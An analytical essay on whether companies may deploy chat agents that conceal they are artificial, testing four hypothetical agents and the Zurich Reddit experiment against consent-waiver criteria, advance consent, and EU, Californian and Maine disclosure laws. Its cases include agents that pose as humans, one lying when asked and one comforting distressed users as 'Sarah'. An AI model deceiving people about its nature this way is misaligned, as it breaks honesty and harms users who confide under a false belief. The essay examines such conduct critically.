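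FDA declined to require review boards to establish that most of the people in question would choose to take part. It thought this would be too burdensome, because people join or refuse studies for many different reasons. That objection is weaker for a chatbot operator, which can spend a week telling a randomly chosen half of its customers that the agent is artificial and count how many leave.

### Minimal risk when bots are part of daily life

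Under the regulation, a study poses minimal risk if the harm or discomfort that researchers expect is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. For an agent, we could ask whether talking to it under a false belief is riskier than people's ordinary dealings with companies and strangers. Agent A passes easily, since its customer risks little more than a wrong answer about a refund, which human employees also give. Agent D probably fails, because some of its users are already in distress and learning the truth could hurt them badly.

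Comparing an agent's risks with those of daily life is a problem because daily life changes. If undisclosed agents become common, being fooled by one becomes an ordinary risk, and the next operator can say that its agent adds no further risk.

In 2008, a committee that advises HHS, the US health department, addressed part of this problem. It recommended comparing a study's risks with those familiar to the average person in the general population, rather than with those in the daily lives of the study's own subjects. Under this standard, researchers couldn't justify exposing people in a dangerous neighbourhood to extra danger by saying they were used to it, and the operator of a dating site full of bots couldn't argue that one more would make no difference to its users. The recommendations are advisory, and HHS says they do not represent its official policy.

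The committee's reading doesn't help if the average person also meets undisclosed agents every day. The committee describes the acceptable level of risk as fixed but doesn't explain how to keep it fixed while ordinary life gets riskier. Boards could simply leave risks from undisclosed agents out of the comparison. They would compare each agent with a similar conversation in which the customer knows who or what is answering, so the standard would stay the same however many operators concealed their agents.

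The definition also doesn't account for how many people are exposed. Suppose each person who deals with an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. In a study with 300 subjects, the chance that anyone is seriously harmed is about 3%. With a million users, we should expect about 100 people to be seriously harmed, although the risk to each is the same. A test for agents should therefore also include the expected number of people harmed.

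Boards don't agree on the risk threshold. Verbeke, Krawczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Acceptability of Individual Studies that use Deception*, reviewed 55 guidance documents and found several definitions of minimal risk. Some documents required less than minimal risk. An Indian guideline classed all deception studies as more than minimal risk, so under that guideline no undisclosed agent could meet the first criterion.

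### Lost revenue and practicability

For an agent, the second criterion would be that the operator could not practicably provide the service if the agent said it was artificial. Under the HHS committee's reading, the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver. It is not enough that obtaining consent is impracticable, and convenience, cost or speed alone should not decide the matter. This reading gives little support to the many operators who would point to lost sales. All 14 of the guidelines that Siriwardana and colleagues compared include some version of the criterion, and they broadly agree that inconvenience is not enough.

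It is less clear how difficult obtaining consent must be to justify a waiver. Laurijssen, van der Graaf and colleagues (2022), in *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, say that the impracticality condition remains unclear and has had less attention than risk or social value. Draft British guidance allows a waiver if normal consent would put a disproportionate burden on time and resources. One document in Verbeke and colleagues' review counts a substantial delay or increase in cost as enough.

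Even on these lenient readings, lost revenue is an odd kind of cost to count. A researcher who needs consent from thousands of former patients has to spend money finding them, and some will have moved or died. A shop can tell its customers in one sentence that the agent is artificial, at almost no expense, and it loses money only because some of them leave when they read it. If that made disclosure impracticable, asking for consent would be impracticable whenever people were likely to refuse.

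Refusals can make it impracticable to require consent for research, because a study may reach the wrong conclusion if certain kinds of people stay out of it. The HHS committee gives this as an example of impracticability. A shop doesn't need a representative sample of the public to answer questions about parcels, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

The operator could also try to define the service as one that disclosure would make impracticable. The committee judges practicability by the aims that researchers write into their plan. Agent A can answer customers' questions while disclosing that it is artificial, but disclosure may well interfere if its aim is to keep as many customers as possible in the chat. A fair test would therefore define the service by what the customer came for.

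Agent D does best on this criterion. Its users came for comfort, and an AI label seems to make a message less comforting, so concealment may give them something they want that disclosure can't. But the same fact counts against Agent D under the would-have-refused test, because users who want comfort from a person might not have written to it if they had known it was an AI.

Other commercial agents can face the same conflict as Agent D. In a typical deception experiment, knowing the truth would change what subjects do during the study, such as how readily they conform, but not necessarily whether they take part. With a commercial agent, the behaviour the operator wants is usually participation itself, such as staying on the line, buying or confiding. Any business lost to disclosure is then evidence that concealment is necessary, as one test requires, but also that people would refuse if they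 knew, which fails the other test, so such an agent can't pass both.

An agent could meet both criteria if disclosure would change how people behave in a conversation they would have had anyway. Suppose a health service has an AI phone its helplines, posing as a worried parent, to check that staff give safe advice. Staff would take more care if they knew the call was a test, so the check depends on concealment. But they would have answered the phone either way, because that is their job. Market researchers already do something similar with human mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to test a business. Some guidelines in Verbeke and colleagues' review are meant to protect the income of the people being tested, and under one, the shopper should ideally buy something.

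The third criterion, about identifiable data, is easier for most agents to meet. Agent A needs an order number to find a parcel, whether or not the customer knows the agent is artificial. But a user may have given Agent D private details only because she thought a person was reading them. Northwestern University's *Guidance for Research Involving Deception or Incomplete Disclosure* (2023) allows a board to require new consent for the use of data if the deception could have influenced the person's decision to take part. By that standard, Agent D's operator should ask a user before keeping or reusing anything she wrote while she believed the agent was a person.

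### A right to know that a partner is artificial

The fourth criterion protects subjects' rights without listing them. Some commenters on the FDA's rule objected that waiving consent always affects subjects' rights, because it takes away their chance to refuse. FDA disagreed. If losing the chance to refuse were enough to fail the criterion, no waiver could ever pass. So the criterion has to protect other rights, but it doesn't specify whether they include a right to know that one's partner is artificial.

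The HHS committee suggests first checking whether a law already gives people the right to be asked for consent. For example, US law generally protects students' records, so a researcher can't get a waiver to collect 20 years of identifiable grades without consent. Similarly, a law requiring agents to disclose that they are artificial would rule out a waiver for concealing it.

If no law applies, the committee asks whether the people affected would generally object if they knew of the waiver and the reason for it. Agent A's customers might not object much. Students surveyed about economics experiments expected to react only mildly to undisclosed actors and computers, though they were thinking of research rather than a shop. Members of r/changemyview were more likely to object, because their forum had banned undisclosed AI content before the Zurich researchers arrived. What counts as harmless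 can vary between communities. The committee gives the example of the placenta, which has a special meaning in some cultures, where using it for research without consent might violate people's rights.

The regulation's requirement to provide the information that a reasonable person would want suggests a moral right to be told about AI involvement when a reasonable person would want to know. This is easier to defend than a right to be told whenever AI is involved, which would apply even to a colleague who had help with an email. Someone about to write about her divorce would want to know whether a person will read it, while someone whose parcel is missing may not care who looks it up. Anyone who sincerely asks whether she is talking to a person has shown that she wants to know.

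On this view, Agents C and D violate a right. Agent A's customer has a right to a true answer if she asks, but perhaps no right to be told if she doesn't. Agent B is an intermediate case, because its photograph and typing delays make a customer less likely to think of asking.

### Whether late disclosure is enough

The fifth criterion has the weakest wording, since it requires giving subjects information only "whenever appropriate". The HHS committee says that researchers in some studies with a waiver don't have to tell subjects anything afterwards, but that boards may want to consider debriefing in deception research. *Determining Waiver of Consent Requirements*, from the National Cancer Institute's central review board (NCI CIRB), goes further, saying that the criterion is intended to require debriefing in such research.

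An operator would need a different disclosure deadline than a researcher does. Standard 8.07 lets psychologists wait until data collection ends, but a shop's chat window may stay open for years, so the deadline should apply to each conversation. Oregon State University advises shorter delays for riskier studies. Agent A's operator might reasonably wait until the email confirming the customer's refund, but any delay would be hard to justify for Agent D.

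*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) discusses social media experiments in which bots play the part of an experimenter's accomplice. It says that researchers may often be able to debrief people easily by announcing the deception on the bot's profile. This would reach only people who looked at the profile again, and a shop's chat agent may not have a profile.

Oregon State also allows a board to excuse researchers from debriefing if the truth might do more harm than the deception. For instance, researchers may not have to tell a student that they chose him for his bad behaviour. If operators could use this exception, it would favour the worst deceptions. The more a user depends on "Sarah", the invented person behind Agent D's messages, the more the truth will hurt that user, and the stronger the operator's case for never revealing it. A better rule would be that operators shouldn't conceal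 anything that will be too painful to reveal later.

Late disclosure alone could not justify concealment, because it is only one of the five criteria and cannot restore the choice the person has lost.

### The agents and the Zurich experiment compared

The table applies the five criteria and the two most important additions to each case. It assumes the operators of the four agents never tell people the truth afterwards. "Unclear" means reasonable boards could disagree.

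| Test | Agent A (silent) | Agent B (photo, delays) | Agent C (says it is human) | Agent D (support "from a person") | Zurich experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Pass: little is at stake | Pass: same service as A | Unclear: depends why the customer asked | Fail: some users are in distress | Unclear: some replies concerned sexual violence |
| Impracticable without concealment | Fail: it can give refunds openly | Fail: the answers don't depend on the photo | Fail: it could answer truthfully | Unclear: openness may reduce comfort | Unclear: depends on the aim |
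| Identifiable data only if needed | Pass: it needs the order details | Pass: same as A | Pass: same as A | Unclear: depends what it stores | Unclear: profiling served the design but added little |
| Rights and welfare | Probably pass, if it answers truthfully when asked | Unclear: it discourages the question | Fail: it lies to someone who asked | Fail: users would want to know before confiding | Fail: the forum banned undisclosed AI |
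| Information afterwards | Fail: none | Fail: none | Fail: none | Fail: none | Mostly fail: a public post, but apparently no individual messages |
| Value that honesty would lose | Fail: none | Fail: none for the customer | Fail: none | Unclear: comfort based on a false belief | Unclear: some added realism |
| Would not have refused | Probably pass: she wants a refund | Unclear: some want a person | Fail: the answer may have decided it | Fail: many came for a person | Fail: many would probably have objected |

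No case passes every test. Agent A is nearly harmless and fails only because its operator has no good reason to conceal that it is artificial. The operator can fix this by adding a one-sentence disclosure to the chat window. Each criterion is either met or not, so the criteria don't show how much worse Agent D is than Agent A. They are better for deciding who may conceal an agent than for judging how badly an operator has treated someone.

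The Zurich experiment is harder to judge on practicability, because other researchers have studied AI persuasion with their subjects' consent, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) didn't conceal the AI, and gave a corrective debriefing to everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) concealed the AI's incentives, but obtained consent to the study, ruled out dangerous topics and revealed everything at the end.

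All three studies measured how AI influences people's beliefs, so the Zurich team didn't need a waiver if that was its aim. If the team needed people who suspected nothing, a board would have had to decide whether the extra realism justified deceiving a forum that had banned bots.

The experiment also exposes a gap in the criteria. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that rules built around individual consent may miss harm to a community as a whole. A board could consider each of the community's main objections as a matter of individual subjects' rights, but it would not have had to consider a human member whom others now suspect of being a bot, because she was never a subject of the experiment. A standard for agents should therefore also count harm to bystanders, and Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community.

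### In favour of the standard

Unlike a blanket ban, the criteria could allow cases such as the AI that tests helplines. They can also be applied without settling whether silence is deception. Oregon State University counts withholding information as a type of deception and Northwestern University doesn't, but Brandeis University applies the same tests to withholding information as to deception. Agent A would therefore face the same tests even if its operator proved that it had only kept quiet about being artificial.

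University boards already have some experience relevant to reviewing a chatbot that poses as an employee. Northwestern's examples of deception include telling participants that they are working with other people when one of those "people" is computer-generated.

FDA says that the criteria have provided appropriate safeguards for over 30 years, and that critics offered no evidence that waivers had reduced public trust. The lack of such evidence is weak support for the criteria, because people who never learn that a board waived their consent can't lose trust over it. Many waivers also have nothing to do with deception. Siriwardana and colleagues' examples include a trial that compared two doses of flu vaccine in 823 American nursing homes and another that compared temperatures for dialysis fluid. These trials show that boards can use the criteria to allow worthwhile research, but they provide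 little evidence of how well the criteria work when a study gives people a false belief.

Under the standard, people who have been deceived should be told the truth afterwards, which is probably the strongest point in its favour. The operators of the four agents have no commercial reason to tell anyone, but the standard would at least require them to explain why they hadn't.

### Operators as judges of their own case

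Regulators wrote the waiver criteria to apply to research, which the Common Rule defines as work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Subjects give up some choice, and in return the public may learn something useful. The international guideline that Siriwardana and colleagues discuss explicitly requires important social value for a waiver, while the US leaves that requirement to its broader research rules. An operator who borrowed only the five US criteria would therefore leave out the main reason for waiving consent.

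A standard for agents would need to restore that condition and say whose benefit counts. The benefit should go to the people deceived or to the public, and be impossible to achieve openly, so higher sales would not qualify. Some guidelines in Verbeke and colleagues' review allow covert research on people in powerful positions, who might otherwise prevent it. That exception would not cover Agent B's operator, which has more power than the people it deceives.

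The more serious problem is that the person who decides whether to disclose the agent may have a conflict of interest. In a shop, the manager who decides that disclosure is impracticable may be the one whose bonus depends on sales. A US review board, by contrast, needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution, and members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can also suspend a study. Rebers, Aaronson and colleagues (2016) reviewed the arguments for waiving consent in *Exceptions to the rule of informed consent for research with an intervention* and concluded that an ethics board always has to approve a waiver.

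Psychology's history suggests that such a rule won't do much if the people who apply it stand to gain. The American Psychological Association's 1982 principle, which Athabasca University quotes, told investigators to check for alternatives to deception. Twenty years later, according to Hertwig and Ortmann, more than half of the studies in one leading social psychology journal still used deception. In two journals of consumer and marketing research, a field that also follows the association's code, the share rose from 43% in the mid-1970s to 56% in the mid-1990s. Hertwig and Ortmann doubt that a method used so often can be a last resort.

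They also found that honest alternatives often existed. Economists study bargaining and gambling without deceiving participants, sometimes asking the same questions as psychologists who do deceive them. Even in research on conformity, where deception might seem necessary, a fifth of the studies published in four leading journals in 1964 did not use it.

These figures don't show that any particular deception was unnecessary, or how common deception would have been without the rule. Deception had become less common in social psychology since the 1970s, and Hertwig and Ortmann agree that stricter ethical guidelines made it less severe. So the rules may have done some good, even though they didn't make deception rare. But researchers needed approval from a review board. A company applying the criteria to itself would have no board and a stronger financial motive, so it would probably find concealment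 necessary even more often.

Independent review would answer part of this objection if the reviewer's decisions were binding, unlike the Zurich committee's advice, and if the reviewer could stop an agent that was already running. The reviewer also shouldn't depend on the operator for income, because that would give it a reason to approve too much.

The reviewer would also need evidence from someone other than the applicant. Hertwig and Ortmann propose that journal editors ask authors how others have studied the same topic, and why the authors can't use existing honest designs. The reviewer could similarly require an operator to name comparable services that disclose their agents, explain why it can't do the same, and report the results of a trial in which it told a random half of its customers that the agent was artificial. Some research guidelines suggest publishing decisions to waive consent,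 and a public register of permitted undisclosed agents would let outsiders challenge a bad decision. The register needn't ruin the helpline check, because staff could know that test calls happen without knowing which calls are tests.

Only operators who wanted to conceal their agents would have to apply for a waiver, so reviewers would not face the hopeless task of checking every chat window in the country. Applicants would need to prove that concealment was necessary because people behave differently when they know the truth, and then persuade the reviewer that those people would have taken part even if they had known. Most shops would probably find it easier to say that the agent is an AI.

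## Two other standards: consent in advance and mandatory disclosure

Reviewing every concealed agent would be slow and would require an independent reviewer. More simply, an operator could ask people beforehand whether they accept being misled, or the law could require every operator to disclose that its agent is artificial. Researchers have tried versions of advance consent since the 1970s, and the European Union has required disclosure since August 2026.

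### Agreeing in advance to be misled

In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) wanted to make the balanced placebo design ethically acceptable. In this kind of drug study, researchers tell half of the participants that they are getting a drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo, but only some people in each half are told the truth. Comparing the four resulting groups separates the drug's own effect from the effect of expecting it. The design requires researchers to lie to two of the groups, and Miller and colleagues knew of nobody who had tried it with patients.

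They proposed authorised deception, in which people learn before they sign up that the researchers will deceive them, but not how. Their model consent form states that the investigators have "intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and that valid results depend on this. It adds that an independent ethics committee has found the form accurate about the major risks and benefits, and that an investigator will explain the rest at the end. The committee's assurance matters because someone who doesn't know what the lie is can't check for herself that it hides nothing dangerous.

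Consent in advance gives people the chance to refuse, which no debriefing can do. But what they have agreed to depends on the wording of the consent form. Miller and colleagues criticise an amphetamine study whose form warned only that some information "may be inaccurate", although the researchers knew they would lie to some participants.

US research rules give researchers a reason to use the method. Texas A&M University's *Guidance and Procedures* (2023) explains that a deceptive study can qualify for an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" (roughly, brief and harmless tasks) only if the researchers tell participants while seeking consent that the study involves deception. Yet deception isn't mentioned in any of the university's five sample statements for this purpose, which say that the form is incomplete or that the researchers will explain the full purpose later. The university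 distinguishes withholding information from giving false information, so someone who agreed to one of these statements has authorised researchers only to withhold information.

Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for online studies, requires a more general kind of consent. Researchers who plan to deceive participants must restrict the study to members who have said they would be comfortable taking part in such a study. According to Prolific's *Can I run studies that deceive participants?*, members can't see when a researcher has applied this filter. Researchers may, for example, tell people that they are interacting with another participant when they are interacting with an AI. Researchers must debrief everyone afterwards, including people who leave early.

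This keeps suspicion low because individual studies carry no warning. But the consent is weaker, because a member who answered the question two years ago may have forgotten it or changed her mind.

### Whether the warning spoils the study

Miller and colleagues describe two experiments in which warning people about possible deception didn't seem to change how they responded, though such a warning might be expected to make them look for it. Holmes and Bennett told students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks, which never came. Students who had first heard that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious as the others and had similar pulse and breathing. Wiener and Erker gave 68 students transcripts from a real rape trial and misinformed some of them about the verdict. Warning half of the students that "you may be purposefully misinformed" did not change how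 they assigned responsibility.

Both warnings were vague, and in the older studies of suspicion, the warnings that changed behaviour were mostly concrete. Miller and colleagues also concede that psychology students may expect deception even without a warning.

*Attitudes and Perceptions Toward Authorized Deception*, by Goo, Frangos and colleagues, summarises a better test by Martin and Katz, who randomly assigned healthy volunteers in a placebo study to authorised or ordinary deception. They found no significant difference in recruitment, retention, or how much pain relief the placebo produced.

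Goo and colleagues then asked participants in one of their own studies how they felt afterward. An investigator had read 78 volunteers a statement that included the words "we will give you misleading information", and none of them withdrew. The volunteers then tried two identical, inert skin creams, one of which the researchers described as a powerful painkiller. After the debriefing, 47 of the 78 returned a usable survey. Sixteen of these had fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain.

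| Answer after the debriefing | Healthy volunteers (31) | Fibromyalgia patients (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Not concerned about the deception | 90% | 69% (difference could be chance) |
| Would definitely have taken part if told exactly how they would be misled | 81% | 44% |
| Would definitely take part in other research | 87% | 38% |

Most of the patients who didn't answer "definitely" answered "probably", so few were hostile. Still, the patients were less enthusiastic than the healthy volunteers, and the least happy people may not have returned the survey. There was also no comparison group deceived in the same way without a warning, so we can't tell whether the warning kept people content.

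The survey shows that warned people try to work out what the trick is. Of the 42 who clearly answered whether they had tried to guess it, 26 said they had, and 14 said they had guessed correctly. Because they answered after hearing the truth, some of those 14 may have given themselves too much credit.

A warning could also put people off taking part. Miller and colleagues cite one clinical study in which telling patients that researchers were withholding details had no substantial effect on enrolment. They argue that if warnings did deter people in other studies, this would show that those people did not want to be deceived, which would be a reason not to deceive them without a warning.

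### Before or after, according to doctors and patients

For *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, Dowrick and colleagues (2007) interviewed 14 family doctors, eight psychiatrists and five patients with experience of depression, all in Liverpool. The team described three versions of an imagined drug trial. In the first, researchers would reveal the deception only at the end. In the second, they would announce beforehand that there would be some deception. In the third, they would tell participants that they would "probably" get a placebo, or "probably" an antidepressant, and this would be true for two-thirds of them.

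Nearly everyone rejected the first version. A doctor said of patients' trust that "once it's contaminated its contaminated". The version with advance notice was the most widely accepted, though some interviewees thought patients would guess the deception, which would make the trial pointless. One doctor had no ethical objection to it but thought "you might as well just do a placebo controlled trial".

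The patients preferred the version that relied on "probably". Dowrick and colleagues report that all five would be likely to join it, but also that one was unlikely to join any of the three, so one of those figures must be wrong. The exact number hardly matters with so few people. The patients seem to have been willing to accept a lot of uncertainty as long as nobody told them anything false.

These interviewees objected to late disclosure much more strongly than most debriefed subjects do. They were only imagining the trial, so they had no past participation to justify and no relief at learning the truth to influence their answers. The stakes were also higher, because the imagined trial was of a treatment for an illness.

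Doctors and patients disagreed about whether a patient's own doctor should know about the deception. Doctors tended to prefer not to know, because they could then be honest with their patients. Patients tended to want their doctor to know, and would hold the doctor responsible even if the doctor didn't. A shop that buys a chat agent from a supplier and never asks how it responds to "are you a person?" is in much the same position as a doctor who would rather not know. Customers would probably still blame the shop.

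### A notice that some partners are artificial

An operator could try authorised deception by showing a notice to everyone who joins. On a support service with both human volunteers and AI agents, it might read:

> About 4 in 10 conversations here are with an AI system and the rest are with trained volunteers. We normally tell you which it was when the conversation ends. If you would rather know from the start, you can choose "always tell me".

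This probably wouldn't preserve what the operator wants. Volunteers in the pain study knew that something was false but not what, whereas users who read this notice know what is being hidden and are unsure only which conversations it applies to. A user who gets a kind reply will wonder whether a person wrote it, and if the comfort depends on being confident that a person did, much of it will be lost.

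Of every 100 people who don't choose "always tell me", 40 are talking to an AI and 60 to a volunteer. Without the notice, the 40 may mistake the AI for a person, but the notice gives all 100 reason to doubt that their partner is human, including the 60 talking to a volunteer. If the service instead labelled each AI agent, nobody would need to doubt. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, the people who complained without knowing who was answering were the least satisfied.

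A vaguer notice, such as "we may mislead you about some aspects of this service", would reveal less. But customers would have good reason to be alarmed by it, and a shop has no independent committee to assure them that the hidden part is harmless.

The notice has to state what share of conversations are with an AI. Otherwise, Agent A's operator could truthfully write "you may be chatting with an AI" when every chat is with an AI, and a customer would reasonably infer that some are with people. The word "probably" in the Liverpool interviews at least matched the actual odds.

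A term buried in a contract wouldn't count as consent in this sense. In the pain study, an investigator read the statement to volunteers and discussed it with them, and Prolific asks its members a separate question. If a shop mentions AI agents on the ninth page of its terms, a customer's click is evidence only that she wanted to buy something.

Consent also requires that people can refuse. A research volunteer who dislikes the form can go home, but a customer whose parcel is missing has already paid the shop and can't take her complaint to a different one. If she has to accept an undisclosed agent or go without her refund, her acceptance is very weak evidence that she consented. Someone dealing with a benefits office has even less choice.

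Distress makes consent even harder. Some of the Liverpool interviewees doubted that a severely depressed patient could properly weigh whether to join a trial that involved deception, and some of Agent D's users will be in a similar state when they see the notice.

The "always tell me" option solves much of this problem. People who care can choose it without giving anything up, and those who don't choose it have at least had a fair chance to. But the operator can then conceal its agents only from people who don't much mind, and it presumably gains least from concealing them from those people. Authorised deception therefore suits research much better than it suits shops or support services. The same is true of games in which players try to spot the AI, because they don't want to be told, at least until the end.

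### The European rule

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, including companies that put an AI system into service under their own name. Providers must design any system that deals directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. This duty does not apply if that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or if the law authorises the system for investigating crime.

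The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers delayed only a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. That delay, until 2 December, applied only to systems already on the market. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, still gives the August date.

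The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the details and address several of the questions about the four agents. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission limits the "obvious" exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot whose replies people may take for a human's does not. The Commission adds that people who are generally aware of chatbots don't necessarily recognise one when they meet it. Agent A's operator therefore can't rely on the argument that everyone half expects software by now.

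It also rules out relying solely on notices such as a term in the contract, an ambiguous label like "assistant", or a general statement that a website's services use AI. The support service's notice about 4 in 10 conversations would almost certainly fail too, because it doesn't identify the conversations it applies to. So operators in the EU can't use authorised deception to avoid the duty to disclose.

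One clear notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people may be distressed or form attachments, and it expects a system to disclose that it is artificial whenever someone asks.

The rule does not cover every case in which someone might be misled. A reply drafted by an AI needs no notice if a person has properly reviewed and sent it, so the rule would not cover Koko's arrangement as Morris described it. The Act also excludes systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. The Commission gives the example of a study that tests whether people can tell an AI's speech from a human's. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might also be excluded, which would leave its subjects to depend on an ethics committee, as they did in Zurich.

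A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the authorities.

### California and the newer state laws

California passed a much narrower law in 2018, effective in 2019. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the main worry at the time was that bots could deceptively influence commerce and politics. The law applies to someone who uses a bot online with intent to mislead another person about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is also to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot does not violate the law.

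The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that these intentions may be hard to prove. Read literally, the wording may also allow a sales bot to pretend to be human if it describes the product accurately, since it may not be deceiving anyone about the content.

A later bill, AB 410, would have closed most of this gap. According to BillTrack50's summary (2025), it would have required bots to disclose at first contact that they were bots, answer questions about this truthfully, and not try to mislead anyone. A committee held the bill in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025), so the older wording seems to remain in force.

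Maine, by contrast, has required a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure since September 2025, but only when a reasonable consumer would believe she was dealing with a person, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* calls this a common baseline across current state laws and notes that Maine doesn't specify when in the conversation the disclosure must come.

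Other states have focused on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires providers to tell users that they are not communicating with a human and to repeat this at intervals, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). Tobey, Carr and Atleson report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) that twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

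These laws reflect different accounts of deception. California's 2019 law covers only intentional deception by an operator, and is narrower than Mahon's definition because it also requires a second purpose. The laws in Maine and the EU apply regardless of the operator's intentions. They are closer to Chisholm and Feehan's account, which counts allowing a false belief as deception even if nobody meant to cause it. But neither law requires anyone to find out what a particular customer believed.

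Maine's and the EU's disclosure rules differ when a reasonable customer can't tell whether Agent A is a person. In Maine, the operator may have no duty to tell her, because she doesn't believe it's a person, but in the EU she must be told, because it isn't obvious that it's an AI. This difference will grow as people come to expect artificial agents. Fewer reasonable consumers will assume they are dealing with a person, so Maine's duty will cover fewer conversations, while the EU's will last until hardly anyone doubts that they are dealing with an AI.

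### For a flat rule

The EU comes fairly close to requiring every agent that deals with the public to disclose that it is artificial, however harmless the conversation.

The first reason for such a rule is that operators don't know why a particular customer might care. Most people asking about a parcel don't care whether they are dealing with an AI, but the customer whose parcel is for a funeral does. If operators had to disclose only when it mattered, they would have to guess what matters to strangers, and they would have a financial interest in underestimating how often disclosure does. A flat rule lets each customer decide for herself whether it matters. The European Commission gives the related reason that people who know they are dealing with an AI can make informed decisions and judge how far to trust it.

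A flat rule is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can open a shop's chat window and see whether there is a notice. Nobody has to establish whether the operator deleted the notice to keep customers or never thought of having one. Nobody has to judge whether disclosure was practicable either, which is the criterion a company could most easily use to excuse itself if it applied the waiver criteria to its own case.

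The third argument, probably the strongest, concerns shared trust. An operator that discloses voluntarily may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, just as a laboratory that is alone in giving up deception bears all the disadvantages of doing so. A rule that requires both operators to disclose removes the rival's advantage. Human staff also benefit, because customers who see no notice have better reason to believe they are dealing with a person.

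That last benefit also helps the few agents that break the rule. Scammers are unlikely to put a notice on their agents, and they are the last people the rule should help, so the authorities would have to pursue offenders.

### Against a flat rule

The Act requires fines to be proportionate, and Agent A's operator can comply by adding one sentence. Both points weaken the objection that threatening the operator with a large fine over a parcel enquiry seems heavy-handed when the agent does almost no harm.

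The harmless cases cause more trouble because there are so many of them. If the same line appears in every chat window, people will stop reading it, and may then miss it in the few places where it matters. The European Commission acknowledges this risk, which it calls "banner blindness", and wants disclosures calibrated to their context. Some participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment falsely remembered seeing a label, which suggests that people already pay labels little attention. A sensible version of the rule would therefore keep Agent A's notice short and make Agent D's hard to miss.

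Some critics think a notice won't protect people even if they read it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites a study by Shi and colleagues in which some users still took a chatbot for a human after the researchers had explicitly identified it as one. People can also become attached to a program they know is artificial. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with it.

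Krook is right that disclosure won't prevent this kind of harm, but that is a reason to add other protections to the rule. The claim that labels may deepen people's trust in an AI is a bigger problem for the rule, because a label could then make a manipulative chatbot more dangerous. The evidence is mixed, though. An AI label made people feel less heard in the experiment by Yin and colleagues, and disclosure made the Chinese freight drivers less responsive.

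The best objection to a flat rule is that it forbids some useful concealment, as when the AI that tests helplines poses as a worried parent. This test fits neither of the Act's two exceptions, and a routine quality check probably isn't scientific research. Yet the test might well meet the waiver criteria, and the staff could authorise test calls in advance. Employees might still find it hard to refuse, so somebody independent should approve the arrangement. This is a good argument for a narrow exemption, but it doesn't justify letting a shop conceal that its agent is artificial.

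Agent D's operator could also object that disclosure would make its messages less comforting. Some users might agree, but the operator can't ask them whether they would accept being misled for comfort without revealing that the agent is artificial.

### The four agents under both standards

The table's entries apply to each agent as first described, with no notice of any kind. Agents A, B and C handle parcels and refunds. The California entries cover only the 2019 law.

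| Agent | Consent in advance | EU, Article 50(1) | California | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (silent) | Fails: nobody asked | Must disclose: helpdesk chats are rarely obvious | Probably lawful: no sale | Must disclose if a reasonable customer would think it human |
| B (photo, delays) | Fails: nobody asked | Must disclose: the photo makes it less obvious | Probably lawful: no sale | Must disclose |
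| C (says it is human) | Fails: a lie to someone who asked | Must disclose, and answer truthfully | Probably lawful unless it lies to sell something | Must disclose |
| D (support "from a person") | Fails: valid consent would be difficult | Must disclose, probably with reminders | Unclear: depends whether it sells the support | Must disclose if the service counts as trade |

California's column looks odd because Agent C lies outright about what it is, yet probably breaks no bot law as long as it is only handling a refund. Legislators were worried about bots that sell things and sway elections, so they had no particular reason to think about a customer who just wants to know who she is talking to. Agent D may also have to comply with the laws on AI companions, if their definitions cover a service that presents its AI as a person.

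Advance consent could make some of these agents acceptable if their operators added a proper notice and a real choice. Agent B's operator could keep the photograph for customers who had agreed not to know whether the agent is human. Agent C is harder to justify this way, because a customer who sincerely asks whether it is human now wants to know, whatever she agreed to when she joined. People should be able to withdraw advance consent, and asking that question is the most natural way to do it.

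The EU's rule has the opposite weakness, because it treats two very different omissions as the same violation. Agent A omitted a sentence about parcels, while Agent D let someone writing about her divorce believe that her counsellor was human. The authorities can consider this difference when they set the fine. EU consumer law also separately prohibits misleading people about a service's main characteristics, which for Agent D's users surely included a human listener.
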